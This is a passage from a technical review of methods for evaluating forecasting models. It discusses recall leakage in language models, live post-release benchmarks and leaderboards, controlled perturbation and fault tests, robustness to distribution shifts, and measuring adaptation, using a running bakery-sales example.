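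Language models can learn past values from text as well as from datasets, because many websites repeat old inflation rates, stock returns and climate figures. If a tester asks a model to forecast inflation for a specific past month, it may reproduce the published figure instead of forecasting.

*Recall Residualisation* proposes a way to separate remembering from forecasting. The tester obtains the model's forecast signal s for each month and separately asks the model to recall the actual value, which gives r. A regression then splits the signal into a part that follows the recalled value and a remainder e:

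s = a + b × r + e

Apparent skill is the correlation between s and the true values, and corrected skill is the correlation between e and the true values. The study measured both for five language models on four public benchmarks, which gave 20 combinations. Apparent skill was as high as 0.93, but corrected skill never exceeded 0.17 in absolute value. In 19 of the 20 combinations, the study's measure of the share due to recall was at least 0.97.

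Dedicated time series models did not show the same problem. They received only the earlier numbers, without the series name or dates, and forecast the same months about as well as a simple model that uses only the latest value. The recall therefore seems to depend on questions that name the series and the month. Hiding the dates may reduce recall, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that some risk of leakage remains.

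A language model that can forecast may still get a low corrected score. If the model recalls every value exactly, r equals the truth, and the regression removes everything in the signal that correlates with the truth. The corrected skill is then zero, even if the model could have forecast well without recall. A benchmark that the model has memorized cannot measure its forecasting ability, so the tester needs outcomes that the model could not have read about.

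## Testing on data newer than the model

The strictest protection against leakage, which Meyer and colleagues ask for, is to score a model only on values recorded after its training ended. Testers do this in two ways, which differ in when they run the model.

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March. In a post-release hold-out, a tester waits until the end of April. For each Sunday since the release, the tester gives the model the bakery's sales up to that day and compares its forecast with the sales that followed. The model was not trained on those later sales, but the tester can see them, and could try several settings and report only the best one or drop a week that went badly. In a registered test, the tester runs the model every Sunday evening and files the forecast with a third party before Monday's sales take place, so nobody can adjust it to fit the outcome.

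### A hold-out from January 2026

Moghadasi and Ghaderi built a post-release hold-out from sources that publish new data continuously. They gave 13 forecasters the data up to 1 January 2026 and scored their forecasts of what came next. Six were pretrained models, all released before that date according to the paper. Four were classical methods, and three were machine learning models trained separately on each dataset. The table compares the best pretrained model in each group with the best of the other seven. The errors are multiples of the seasonal naive forecast's average error on the earlier data.

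| Data | Series | Period forecast | Best pretrained | Best other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 500 | 14 days | 0.689 | 0.870 | −21% |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 500 | 13 weeks | 1.073 | 1.202 | −11% |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 500 | 8 months | 0.620 | 0.746 | −17% |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 48 hours | 1.043 | 1.093 | −5% |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 48 hours | 0.895 | 0.903 | −1% |
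| Danish electricity, hourly | 46 | 48 hours | 1.155 | 1.045 | +11% |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 14 days | 2.390 | 2.405 | −1% |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi judged the models by their average rank across the series in each group, and pretrained models won five of the seven groups. Theta, a classical method, came first on electricity, although the best pretrained models were not significantly worse. A pretrained model ranked first on exchange rates, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi did not count this as a win because a test found no significant difference among the 13 forecasters, which included the seasonal naive forecast.

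Each group has only one forecast origin, which is the main weakness. The weather, air quality and electricity results all come from 1 and 2 January 2026. Electricity demand on New Year's Day is unlike demand on an ordinary Thursday, so Theta may not stay the most accurate for the rest of the year. The exchange rate result covers only two weeks, but it fits the earlier finding that repeating the last known rate is hard to beat.

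A more consistent fault was that the six pretrained models' forecast ranges were too narrow. An 80% range should contain the outcome 80% of the time. Averaged across the seven groups, Moirai-2.0's ranges contained it only 71% of the time, and the other five models' ranges were also below 80%. Theta's ranges contained it 89% of the time. A baker who relied on ranges that were too narrow would run out of bagels more often than planned.

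Data newer than the model can also come from a domain the model was trained on. The largest gains were on Wikipedia page views, which TimesFM's developers say make up most of its training data, with about 100 billion values up to late 2023. Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared the TimesFM and Chronos models on the same series so that differences in difficulty would largely cancel out. The TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better on Wikipedia data but only 0.09 places better elsewhere. The effect is modest, and TimesFM's design may simply suit page views, which can jump overnight. Still, a hospital should not expect the same gains when forecasting admissions.

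### How TS-Arena registers forecasts

*TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform for registered tests. It started with 186 series on electricity demand, generation and prices from German, Finnish and US data providers. The platform groups them into 14 challenges, and each challenge starts one round a day:

1. The platform gives participants the latest 1,000 values of each series.
2. Participants run their models and upload forecasts, covering one day for quarter-hourly data and three days for hourly data.
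3. Registration closes before the next value arrives, so participants have just under 15 minutes or just under an hour.
4. Once the actual values are in, the platform computes each model's error relative to a naive forecast and updates the leaderboard.

The platform also stores every vintage of its data, so researchers can check later what a model could have known.

A value with a future timestamp may already be known. For example, European power exchanges set day-ahead prices by auction around midday on the day before delivery. TS-Arena opens its rounds for these prices at 14:00 and 15:00 UTC, when the results are normally out, so the forecast horizon has to start after the last published price.

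To fill the leaderboard, the researchers ran the challenges on data from 2025 and let each model enter on its release date. The first published results therefore amount to a post-release hold-out with more than 5,000 rounds, not registered forecasts. The researchers rated the models with Elo, the system used in chess, in which a model gains points by having a lower error than another model in the same round.

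| Model | Rounds | Elo rating | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1,488 | 1289 | 0.732 |
| TiRex | 3,319 | 1270 | 0.682 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 1,150 | 1263 | 0.767 |
| Seasonal naive | 5,105 | 922 | 0.975 |

On the chess scale, these ratings imply that Chronos-2 would beat the seasonal naive forecast in about 89% of rounds but would beat TiRex in only 53%. Pretrained models therefore have a clear advantage over the naive forecast, but it is unclear how the top models rank against each other.

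TiRex has a lower average error than Chronos-2 despite its lower Elo rating. *TS-Arena* attributes this to TiRex's more consistent accuracy. But TiRex entered at the end of May and Chronos-2 in mid-October, so their averages cover different seasons, and Chronos-2's average error may be higher only because autumn was harder to forecast. The Elo comparison is fairer because it uses only rounds that both models entered.

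The results also leave out some of the hardest series. The researchers excluded power generation from coal and gas, which often stays at zero and then spikes, because the platform can't yet supply covariates such as the weather. A grid operator who needs to forecast those spikes would learn little from the leaderboard.

### Impermanent and LiveHouse-TS

*Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on activity from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It follows 400 of the site's most popular projects and counts new issues, proposed changes, code uploads and stars. The models forecast these counts by the hour, day, week and month. Each forecast starts one horizon after the previous one, and the researchers leave out the newest because its data may be incomplete.

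In the results up to 12 February 2026, the four pretrained models ranked above all seven other methods. Garza and colleagues divide each model's error by the error of a model that always forecasts zero. For point forecasts, the median ratio was 0.61 for TimesFM-2.5 and between 0.76 and 0.79 for the other three pretrained models. Among the other seven methods, the seasonal naive forecast had the lowest median ratio, at 1.27.

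The results for probabilistic forecasts were much worse. TimesFM-2.5 had a median ratio of 1.06 and every other model had one above 2, so each model did worse than always forecasting zero in at least half of the cases. This is probably because many projects have no activity in most hours, so a forecast of zero is often correct. The hourly forecasts had also started only four days before the results, so they provide little evidence of how well the models perform as the data changes over time.

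*LiveHouse-TS* is broader, with 17 public data streams from 11 domains, including river flow, bike sharing, news coverage and GDP. It scores each model only on values released after the model joined. To compare models that joined at different times, it uses either a fixed period, such as the last month, or only the forecasts that both models made.

Testing on data newer than the model also measures whether forecasts improve as the date being forecast approaches. If a model forecasts a bakery's Saturday sales on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, its error should shrink with each forecast.

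The June 2026 results covered eight pretrained models and four classical ones. TimesFM-2.5 had the best average rank on point forecasts, 3.3 out of 12, but averaged 9.2 on probabilistic forecasts, behind the classical method ARIMA. Moirai-2.0 came first on probabilistic forecasts, with an average rank of 2.3. Chronos-2 averaged 3.8 on point forecasts but 7.3 on probabilistic ones, although GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME all rank it first on probabilistic forecasts. *LiveHouse-TS* concludes that the older suites fail to measure how well models withstand changing data.

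There are reasons to doubt this explanation. Changing data should also have hurt the point forecasts of TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2, but those forecasts stayed among the best. In *Impermanent*, TimesFM-2.5 had the best probabilistic forecasts by a wide margin. In LiveHouse-TS's own weekly rankings for July, Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS took turns in first place.

The cause could be technical. If a model supplies only one number, the benchmark scores it as if the model were certain of that number. A model whose quantiles failed to reach the scoring program would therefore do well on point forecasts and badly on probabilistic ones, as these two did. Testers should rule this out before attributing the result to changing data.

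### Live tests on event questions

Live tests are especially useful for language models, whose training data may cover any past event. *ForecastBench* (2024) tests models on the probability of future events, using only questions whose answers nobody knows at the time of submission. Some questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms. Others, such as whether a stock price will rise by a certain date, come from data series. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores 0.09.

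In the original 2024 comparison, expert human forecasters clearly beat the best language model. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system, which ranked highest, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models.

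The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* compares the newest systems with humans indirectly. The superforecasters last took part in 2024 and answered entirely different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. The institute says this comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for the autumn of 2026.

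A good score on market questions may also reflect the market's accuracy, because ForecastBench gives entrants the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared entrants with a forecaster who copies that price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares people and AI systems more directly by having them answer the same questions in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Based on these two tests, the best AI systems are about level with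 top human forecasters on this kind of question.

### What a live test can deliver before release

Registered tests rule out leakage, but Shchur and colleagues argue that they are poorly suited to developing a model because results can take months. A developer can run a static suite on twenty versions of a model and see which tasks went badly each time, but in a live test every new version has to wait for new outcomes. Shchur and colleagues therefore see live tests as complements to static suites such as fev-bench.

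A separate objection to withheld test data, as used in Kaggle contests, is that developers don't see the errors on individual series. Live tests can avoid this problem. For example, TS-Arena publishes its inputs, forecasts and outcomes every quarter, though the archive then becomes another static dataset.

The wait for new data depends on how many outcomes the tester needs. Nicolaysen (2026), in *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, tested three pretrained models shortly after Mistral AI released two of them on 15 October 2026. The models forecast carbon emissions per unit of electricity in nine Nordic zones, four days ahead. On 361 forecast origins from 2025, which might overlap with the training data, the pretrained models' percentage errors were 0.95 to 1.35 points lower than those of two existing methods. On 14 origins after the release, they were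 0.73 to 1.33 points lower.

The similar results are reassuring, but Nicolaysen had calculated in advance that a test with 14 origins could reliably detect only differences of about 3 points or more. The study therefore recorded all six comparisons as undetermined, although four would have passed an ordinary significance test. By the same formula, detecting a 1-point difference would take about 70 daily origins, or ten weeks. In one zone, the emissions figure did not change during the 14 forecasts, so even the simplest method predicted it exactly.

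Early leads can also disappear. ForecastBench publishes preliminary scores after about ten days but waits 50 days before adding a system to its main ranking. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary list in March 2026, but only one was in April. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the change shows why ForecastBench waits before adding systems to the main ranking.

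The table shows how many separate forecast periods a developer could complete before release if they stopped changing the model eight weeks earlier.

| Data | Horizon | Completed periods in eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 24 hours | 56 |
| Daily | 7 days | 8 |
| Daily | 28 days | 2 |
| Weekly | 13 weeks | 0 |
| Monthly | 12 months | 0 |

Eight weeks of data are enough for a useful test of next-day electricity forecasts, but not of yearly sales plans. A test that short will also probably include no unusual event. If a new competitor opens across the street once every two years on average, for example, the chance of it happening in a given eight weeks is about 7%.

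The test also depends on which data arrive on time. LiveHouse-TS left 7 of its 17 streams out of the June results because they had gaps. In one of Nicolaysen's zones, more than half of the hourly values after the release were missing, and the study filled them in by a fixed rule. Many kinds of data, such as hospital admissions and shop sales, have few public streams. A buyer who has such data can run the model on new data privately, without acting on the forecasts, and store each forecast before the outcome arrives.

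Developers can shorten the wait because they know when their training data end. If the data end in December and the release is in June, they have several months of newer data for a hold-out, whereas outsiders often have to rely on data from after the release. Developers could also train a second version on data that end a year earlier and test it on the following year. That test would cover every season, but the second version's parameters would differ from those of the released model.

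## Changing the data on purpose

In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's test on data from January 2026, a classical method ranked ahead of every pretrained forecaster on Danish electricity. The cause could be the New Year holiday, the small number of series or something particular to the Danish grid, but the results don't show which. Collected datasets differ in many ways at once, so testing on them can show that a model fails but seldom why. A controlled test changes one property of a series, holds the rest fixed and compares the model's forecasts before and after the change.

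### A level break at different distances

In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) generated 300 artificial monthly series of 144 values each and had three methods forecast the last 18 values. They then made copies in which the level jumps once, by three times a typical standard deviation. Each copy matches its original exactly up to the jump, so any difference in error comes from the jump. Many generators draw the series and the disturbance from the same stream of random numbers, so adding a jump also changes the underlying series. Their software avoids this by using a separate stream for each.

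The time between the jump and the forecast origin affected each method differently. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the last year, so only a jump within that year hurt it. NHITS, a neural network whose input covered the last 18 months, was barely affected by older jumps but did much worse after recent ones. AutoETS, a classical smoothing method fitted to the whole history, lost a little accuracy from any jump at least six months old, but far less than the other two when the jump was exactly six months old. These patterns follow from how much history each method uses, so they mainly confirm that the test works. The test would reveal more about a pretrained forecaster, but the experiment did not include one.

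In this test the jump also raises or lowers the values to be forecast. A tester could instead alter only the history, and a model that does well on one test can do badly on the other. Suppose a bakery's recorded sales drop from 500 bagels a day to 300 in the last two weeks. If a rival has opened, next week's sales will also be around 300, and a good model should follow the drop. But the same records could come from a till that failed to record some sales, in which case the true figure next week will be around 500 and a good model should ignore the drop. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) draws this distinction between corrupting a model's input and intervening on the process that generates the data. It argues that tests of corrupted input can't reveal how a model fails on clean data.

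### Strengthening one feature of a real series

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) change the history and future of real series together. Their method, CaFE, strengthens one of eight features that a series already has.

| Feature | What CaFE strengthens |
|---|---|
| Trend | The slope of the series |
| Multiple cycles | The size of each cycle |
| Changing seasonality | The difference between large and small cycles |
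| Regime switching | The gap between two levels |
| Intermittency | The difference between large and small events |
| Common factor | The movement that several series share |
| Dependence between series | The delayed effect of one series on another |
| Covariate response | The effect of a covariate on the target |

For trend, the procedure works as follows:

1. **Profile.** CaFE fits a straight line to the history of a real window. It keeps the window only if the line explains at least 20% of the variance and the two halves of the history slope the same way.
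2. **Strengthen.** It draws three random factors between 1.25 and 3 and makes three copies, multiplying the slope by one factor in each. The last observed value stays where it was, and the steeper line continues through the forecast period.
3. **Check.** It refits the line to confirm the new slope, and checks that the deviations from the line are unchanged and that no sales figure has become negative. The change in the forecast period must also be large enough to measure. If one copy fails, CaFE drops all three.
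4. **Compare.** The model forecasts the original and the copies, and CaFE compares the change in the forecast with the change in the actual values.

The comparison gives a response error:

response error = √( Σ (forecast change − true change)² / Σ (true change)² )

Suppose the bakery sold 500 bagels on Sunday and its sales rise by 2 a day. CaFE doubles the slope to 4.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
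|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales, original | 502 | 504 | 506 |
| Actual sales, steeper trend | 504 | 508 | 512 |
| True change | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Forecast, original | 501 | 503 | 504 |
| Forecast, steeper trend | 503 | 505 | 506 |
| Forecast change | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The response error is √((0² + 2² + 4²) / (2² + 4² + 6²)) = √(20/56), or about 0.60. A forecast that changes by exactly the true amount scores 0, and one that does not change scores 1. A forecast that changes by 2.5 times the true amount scores 1.5, which is worse than not changing.

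Subtracting one forecast from the other cancels any error they share. If both forecasts were 50 bagels too low every day, the response error could still be 0. Zhang and colleagues therefore report the ordinary forecast error on the altered series as well.

### Accurate forecasts with a poor response

Zhang and colleagues tested seven pretrained forecasters and four simple methods on GIFT-Eval data with short, medium and long horizons, and on 20 tasks from fev-bench. The table shows some of the trend results for short horizons, with forecast error in multiples of the average seasonal change in the original history.

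| Method | Response error | Forecast error on the altered series |
|---|---|---|
| Linear trend | 0.00 | 8.07 |
| Latest value repeated | 1.00 | 4.37 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.18 | 2.05 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.37 | 2.22 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 2.11 | 2.26 |
| Seasonal naive | 2.21 | 3.92 |

Fitting a straight line to each series and extending it gave a better trend response than every pretrained forecaster in all four sets of tests, but the least accurate forecasts of the same series. Its trend response is necessarily perfect because CaFE adds a straight line to the data, and a line fitted to the sum is the line fitted to the original data plus the added one.

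The pretrained forecasters' scores above 1 are more informative. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models pull their forecasts towards the average. A response that was only too weak would score between 0 and 1, but the way CaFE steepens a trend can explain the higher scores. CaFE keeps the last value fixed, so a steeper rise lowers all the earlier values and their average. A model that relies on this average will lower its forecast when actual sales rise. The seasonal naive forecast shows the effect. When the bakery's slope doubles, last Monday's sales fall by 12 bagels, so the forecast for next Monday also falls by 12 while actual sales rise by 2. Over the week, the response error is 1.57.

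Of the six pretrained forecasters tested on all four sets, only Chronos-2 scored below 1 on trend, with 0.84 at long horizons, 0.93 on fev-bench and just under 1 at medium horizons. But flattening a steep trend is not always a mistake. CaFE continues the steeper line through the forecast period by design, whereas a real bakery's growth may slow as it runs out of new customers.

The models responded better to most other features. At short horizons, TimesFM-3 scored 0.34 when CaFE strengthened multiple cycles and 0.39 when it widened the gap between two levels. On intermittent series, the pretrained forecasters scored between 0.90 and 1.02, little better than no response. These scores may be close to the best possible, because the true change depends on the sizes of future events, which may be unpredictable.

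CaFE can also produce new copies on demand, which makes memorized answers less useful. Across ten sets of random factors, the models' ranking barely changed at short horizons and did not change at medium and long ones. These repeats used the same real windows, so they do not show whether the ranking would hold on other data. When Zhang and colleagues used the response scores to choose models for unaltered data, the choices improved only modestly.

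They also fine-tuned Chronos-2 on 10,159 pairs of original and altered series and tested it on series left out of training. They did this three times, each time with a different training goal.

| Training goal | Change in forecast error | Change in response error |
|---|---|---|
| Lower forecast error | −6.58% | −4.70% |
| Lower response error | +11.83% | −20.79% |
| Both | −3.80% | −20.40% |

Training for response alone made the forecasts less accurate, probably because the response error ignores mistakes that both forecasts share, such as getting the overall level wrong. Training for both response and accuracy kept almost all of the improvement in response and also reduced forecast error. However, CaFE made the test pairs the same way as the training pairs, so the model may have learned to follow CaFE's alterations without getting better at following real changes.

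### Missing values, noise and faulty records

A failed sensor or till corrupts the recorded history but not the true future, so a test of such faults should change only the history. *t0* reports such a test on three pretrained forecasters: Chronos-2, TiRex and t0-alpha, the model it introduces. The researchers deleted between 10% and 75% of the values in each history, either at scattered points or in continuous blocks, as a sensor outage would. At every rate, scattered gaps reduced every model's accuracy more than blocks did, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

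The likely reason is that these models process consecutive values in groups, called patches. Suppose a model divides 28 days of bakery sales into four one-week patches. Losing one whole week leaves three patches complete, whereas losing seven scattered days can damage all four. How much the errors grew also depended on the data. With 75% of points missing at random, errors on a series of COVID-19 deaths rose to between 4.4 and 6.5 times their original size, while errors on operational data recorded at high frequency barely changed.

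Random noise can change which model is best. *EIDOS* (2026), which introduces another pretrained forecaster, reports tests with noise added to the histories in GIFT-Eval. Chronos-2 was more accurate on clean data, but its errors grew faster as noise increased. Once the noise reached 0.8 times each series' standard deviation, EIDOS was more accurate, although its error had risen by 32%. For a bakery whose daily bagel sales have a standard deviation of 80, that much noise means a typical recording error of 64 bagels a day. A working till would never be that far off, so the baker should still prefer Chronos-2. EIDOS might be the better choice for data from a cheap outdoor sensor, which could have errors that large.

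In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on more complex faults, using six datasets on energy, electricity use and weather. They placed each fault where it was likely to affect the forecast most. The table gives the median increase in squared error for four of the models. LSTM is an older type of neural network.

| Fault in the history | Seasonal naive | LSTM | Chronos | TimesFM |
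|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief spike with distorted timing | 11% | 0% | 3% | 8% |
| Broken link between series | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| New level, trend and cycle, with missing blocks | 26,800% | 9% | 69,000% | 87,200% |
| Sensor fault that spreads to other series | 2,600% | 8% | 5,800% | 10,200% |

Spikes and broken links barely changed the models' accuracy ranking, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.95 between clean and faulty data. Across all faults, though, models that were more accurate on clean data tended to lose more accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between accuracy and robustness. Zhao and colleagues conclude that pretrained forecasters are accurate but fragile.

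The third row does not support that conclusion well. Zhao and colleagues describe this fault as a change in the process that generates the data, such as a power grid entering emergency operation. Yet they score the forecasts against the original future, as if the process had never changed. In the bakery example, a rival has opened, but the test still uses 500 bagels as the right answer. A model that follows the new level gets a huge error, while one that hardly reacts to recent values looks robust. The fault increased the squared error of simply repeating the latest value by 27,400%, mostly because it had moved that value so far. The LSTM, whose squared error on clean data was 42% higher than TimesFM's, may have held up because it reacts little to recent input. CaFE's response error would count that weak reaction as a failure.

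### Large shifts that do little harm

Testers often rate a shift by how much the new data differ from the old, and expect larger shifts to harm forecasts more. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested this on three road traffic datasets without altering any values. In each dataset, they compared weekdays with weekends, peak with off-peak hours, and one group of sensors with sensors elsewhere, which gave nine shifts in total.

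Each shift was rated with three measures: the difference in means, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) and the Wasserstein-1 distance, which for two lists of equal length is the average gap between values of the same rank. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 then forecast the traffic without further training. In seven of the nine shifts, both models did at least as well on the shifted data as on the original. In the LargeST-SD dataset, the shift rated mildest worsened the forecasts most.

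| Shift in LargeST-SD | Wasserstein-1 distance, vehicles per 15 minutes | Change in error, Chronos-2 | Change in error, TimesFM-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday to weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| To sensors elsewhere | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |
| Peak to off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |

Some of the improvement occurs only because quiet roads are easier to forecast. Across the nine shifts, severity and damage had a rank correlation of −0.47, which is not statistically significant. The correlation was about zero after Bishi and colleagues adjusted for difficulty by comparing the models with a historical average. The sensor result in the table also reversed when they grouped the sensors differently. The weekend failure was more robust, and the historical average beat both pretrained models on weekends.

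Input normalization may explain why severity and damage can come apart. Before forecasting, these models subtract the mean m of the history x and divide by its standard deviation s, then reverse both steps at the end:

f(x) = s × g((x − m) / s) + m

Here g is the network itself. Multiplying every value by a positive number a and adding b leaves the normalized input unchanged, so f(ax + b) = a × f(x) + b. Suppose a bakery sells 200 more bagels on every day of the history and the forecast period. The forecast also rises by 200 and its error stays the same, although the Wasserstein-1 distance is 200. Bishi and colleagues confirmed this property in the released models, apart from small rounding errors.

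Normalization can't be the whole explanation, because measuring severity on the normalized data did not restore the link between severity and damage. All three measures also ignore the order of the values, so they would show no shift when the shop moved its promotions from Saturday to Wednesday, even though that change broke the model that relied on the weekday.

The weekend failure probably has to do with missing information. Chronos-2's error rose by 67% on Saturdays but only 2% on Sundays. Its input covered the previous 128 hours, so a forecast made on Saturday afternoon used data going back only to Monday morning, and the only weekend traffic came from earlier that day. By Sunday afternoon, the input included all of Saturday. A two-week history would test this explanation, but Bishi and colleagues report results only for shorter ones, which helped little or made the forecasts worse. Their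 evidence also comes from two models and one kind of data, so severity scores may work better with other models or data.

### Quality and stability

Measuring degradation alone can mislead testers. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) point out in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* that a weak model may degrade little because it had little accuracy to lose. They study motion prediction, which forecasts where cars and other road users will go next. They held out 15% of about 45,000 recorded driving scenes, choosing scenes that were extreme in one respect, such as safety risk, and trained the models on the rest.

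On the split by safety risk, the final-position error of a naive model that ignored the map and all other traffic rose by 3%, from 10.96 metres in familiar scenes to 11.29 metres in risky ones. The error of Wayformer, a much larger model, rose by 11%, from 2.11 to 2.36 metres. The naive model looks more robust when judged by the percentage increase, although its error in risky scenes is almost five times as large.

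Navarro and colleagues therefore compute two scores, both with the same formula:

score = √( (reference error / model error in familiar scenes) × (reference error / model error in held-out scenes) )

For quality, the reference is the naive model. For stability, it is the same model trained and tested on an ordinary random split. For Wayformer's final position in the example above, quality is √((10.96/2.11) × (11.29/2.36)), or about 5.0. Navarro and colleagues average such scores over five error measures. Averaging their results over three splits, by safety risk, road layout and the number of irrelevant road users, gives these figures:

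| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |

The naive model is the most stable and the least accurate. Wayformer balances the two better, but its average doesn't show a serious weakness. On the split by safety risk, its predicted paths came too close to other road users in 6.6% of risky scenes, compared with 5.3% for the naive model. Buyers should check such safety measures separately from the average.

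Stability also depends on how difficult the scenes are. The naive model scores above 1 only because of the split by road layout. Its error in familiar scenes was 8.0 metres in that split, compared with 10.6 metres in the random split, probably because the scenes were easier. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, so small differences in stability may come from chance in training.

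### Whether altered series are realistic

If an altered series could never occur, a model's failure on it may not matter. Zhang and colleagues compared their altered copies with real windows from the same datasets. On average, 88% of the strengthened statistics fell within the range covered by the middle 99% of real windows, compared with 97% for other real windows. For trend, the figure was only 72%. The models' poor responses to stronger trends therefore come partly from slopes steeper than almost any in the original data.

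Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed their faults rather than taking them from records of real incidents. They based each type on documented failures, but this does not show that faults of the size they used are common.

Fully artificial data give testers the most control. *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting under Distribution Shifts* (Özdemir, Gastinger and colleagues, 2026) used them to test models that forecast events between pairs of participants, such as negotiations between countries. The researchers built in one pattern at a time: events that repeat, events that follow a cycle, or participants who deal mostly with their own group. Each pattern had a stable version and one that changed two thirds of the way through. The models largely recovered repetition and cycles in the stable versions, and had the most trouble when the groups changed. Another dataset had no pattern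 at all, so a score clearly above chance on it would reveal a fault in the test.

But artificial data can lack obvious features of real data. Sprangers and colleagues also trained small models on series from their generators, which failed on real hourly data. The daily cycle had a median seasonal strength of 0.03 in the artificial hourly series and 0.92 in the real ones, on a scale where 1 is the strongest. Adding daily cycles to the training series cut the errors by 43% to 63%. A stress test built on the original series would have left out the most important pattern in hourly data.

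Dividing up real data, as Navarro and colleagues do, avoids implausible values but gives less control. Their unusual road layouts were mostly long, straight corridors, which also require fewer manoeuvres, so the effect of the layout can't be separated from that of easier driving.

Testers can make altered series more credible by basing the size of each change on past records. If a bakery's worst lasting drop in sales was 35%, the tester could simulate drops of 10%, 20%, 35% and 50% and report the model's error for each. The first three are no larger than a drop the bakery has already had, while the 50% drop shows how quickly the model's accuracy would decline beyond anything on record.

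## Testing whether a model can adapt

Most stress tests change the data but not the model. Like a zero-shot score, their results can't show how much the bakery's forecasts would improve, or how soon, if the model were given two months of sales from after the rival opened. To measure that, a tester has to decide in advance what new information the model gets, then compare its error on the same dates with and without it.

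### What the tester has to fix

| Way of adapting | Fix before the test | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Longer history | Number of past steps, and how many come from after the change | Error at several history lengths |
| Covariates or worked examples in the input | Which ones, who picks them, and when each value became known | Error with them, without them, and with unrelated ones |
| Fine-tuning | Which observations, which parameters may change, training steps and computing time | Error against number of observations, and error on the old data |
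| Online updating | How often the model updates, on which outcomes, and after what delay | Error over time, time to recover, and cost per update |

Some methods fall between these rows. *SWIFT* (2026) fine-tunes the model separately for each forecast, using only observations available at the forecast origin, so the tester should count its computing time per forecast.

Even history length involves a trade-off. If the model gets eight weeks of sales, three quarters of its input still shows the old level two weeks after the rival opens. Cutting the history to two weeks removes the old level but leaves only two examples of each weekday. When Bishi and colleagues shortened their traffic history from 128 hours to 24, weekday errors more than doubled for both models.

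### Speed of recovery and loss of old skill

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues against universal forecasting models, proposes time to recovery as the main measure of adaptability. This is the number of steps after a break until the model's error is back at its earlier level. A single lucky day can look like a recovery, so it is safer to use a weekly average. The tester also has to allow some tolerance. In the bakery example, Model B's error rose from 30 bagels to 60, then fell to 32 once it had new data. The model never recovers under the strict definition, but it does if the tester accepts errors up to 10% above the old level.

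A model that recovers quickly can still add more total error than one that recovers slowly. Suppose the seasonal naive forecast misses by 40 bagels a day before the rival opens, by 160 in the first week after, and by 40 again from the second week. It recovers in seven days, with 7 × 120 = 840 bagels of extra error. If model B gets its new data after three weeks, it takes three times as long to recover but adds only 21 × 30 = 630 bagels of extra error by then. Testers should therefore report the total extra error alongside the recovery time.

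Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate on data it used to forecast well. The loss in accuracy is its error on that data after fine-tuning minus its error before. If a chain fine-tunes a model on the one branch with a new rival, and errors at the other branches rise from 30 bagels to 45, the loss is 15 bagels. This matters if the chain uses the fine-tuned model everywhere, but much less if it keeps the original parameters for the other branches.

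### Worked examples in the input

A baker who needs a forecast for the week of a street fair could give a forecasting model data from four earlier fairs as examples. Saha and Shmakov (2026) built iAmTime for this kind of input in *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks*. Each example pairs a history with the values that followed, and the model uses the examples without changing its parameters. Earlier models that handled several kinds of task first needed fine-tuned output layers, according to *In-context Pre-trained Time-Series Foundation Models adapt to Unseen Tasks* (2026).

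Saha and Shmakov tested iAmTime with correct examples, with spoiled examples and with no examples. The table again shows skill relative to the seasonal naive forecast, where higher is better, except for the last column, which shows a relative error, where lower is better.

| Examples supplied | Skill, fev-bench tasks with one series | Relative error, GIFT-Eval tasks with one series |
|---|---|---|
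| Four correct examples | 37.8% | 0.354 |
| None | 37.1% | 0.351 |
| Outcomes hidden | 36.8% | 0.347 |
| Outcomes swapped between examples | 30.9% | 0.491 |
| Examples of a different task | 20.4% | 0.912 |

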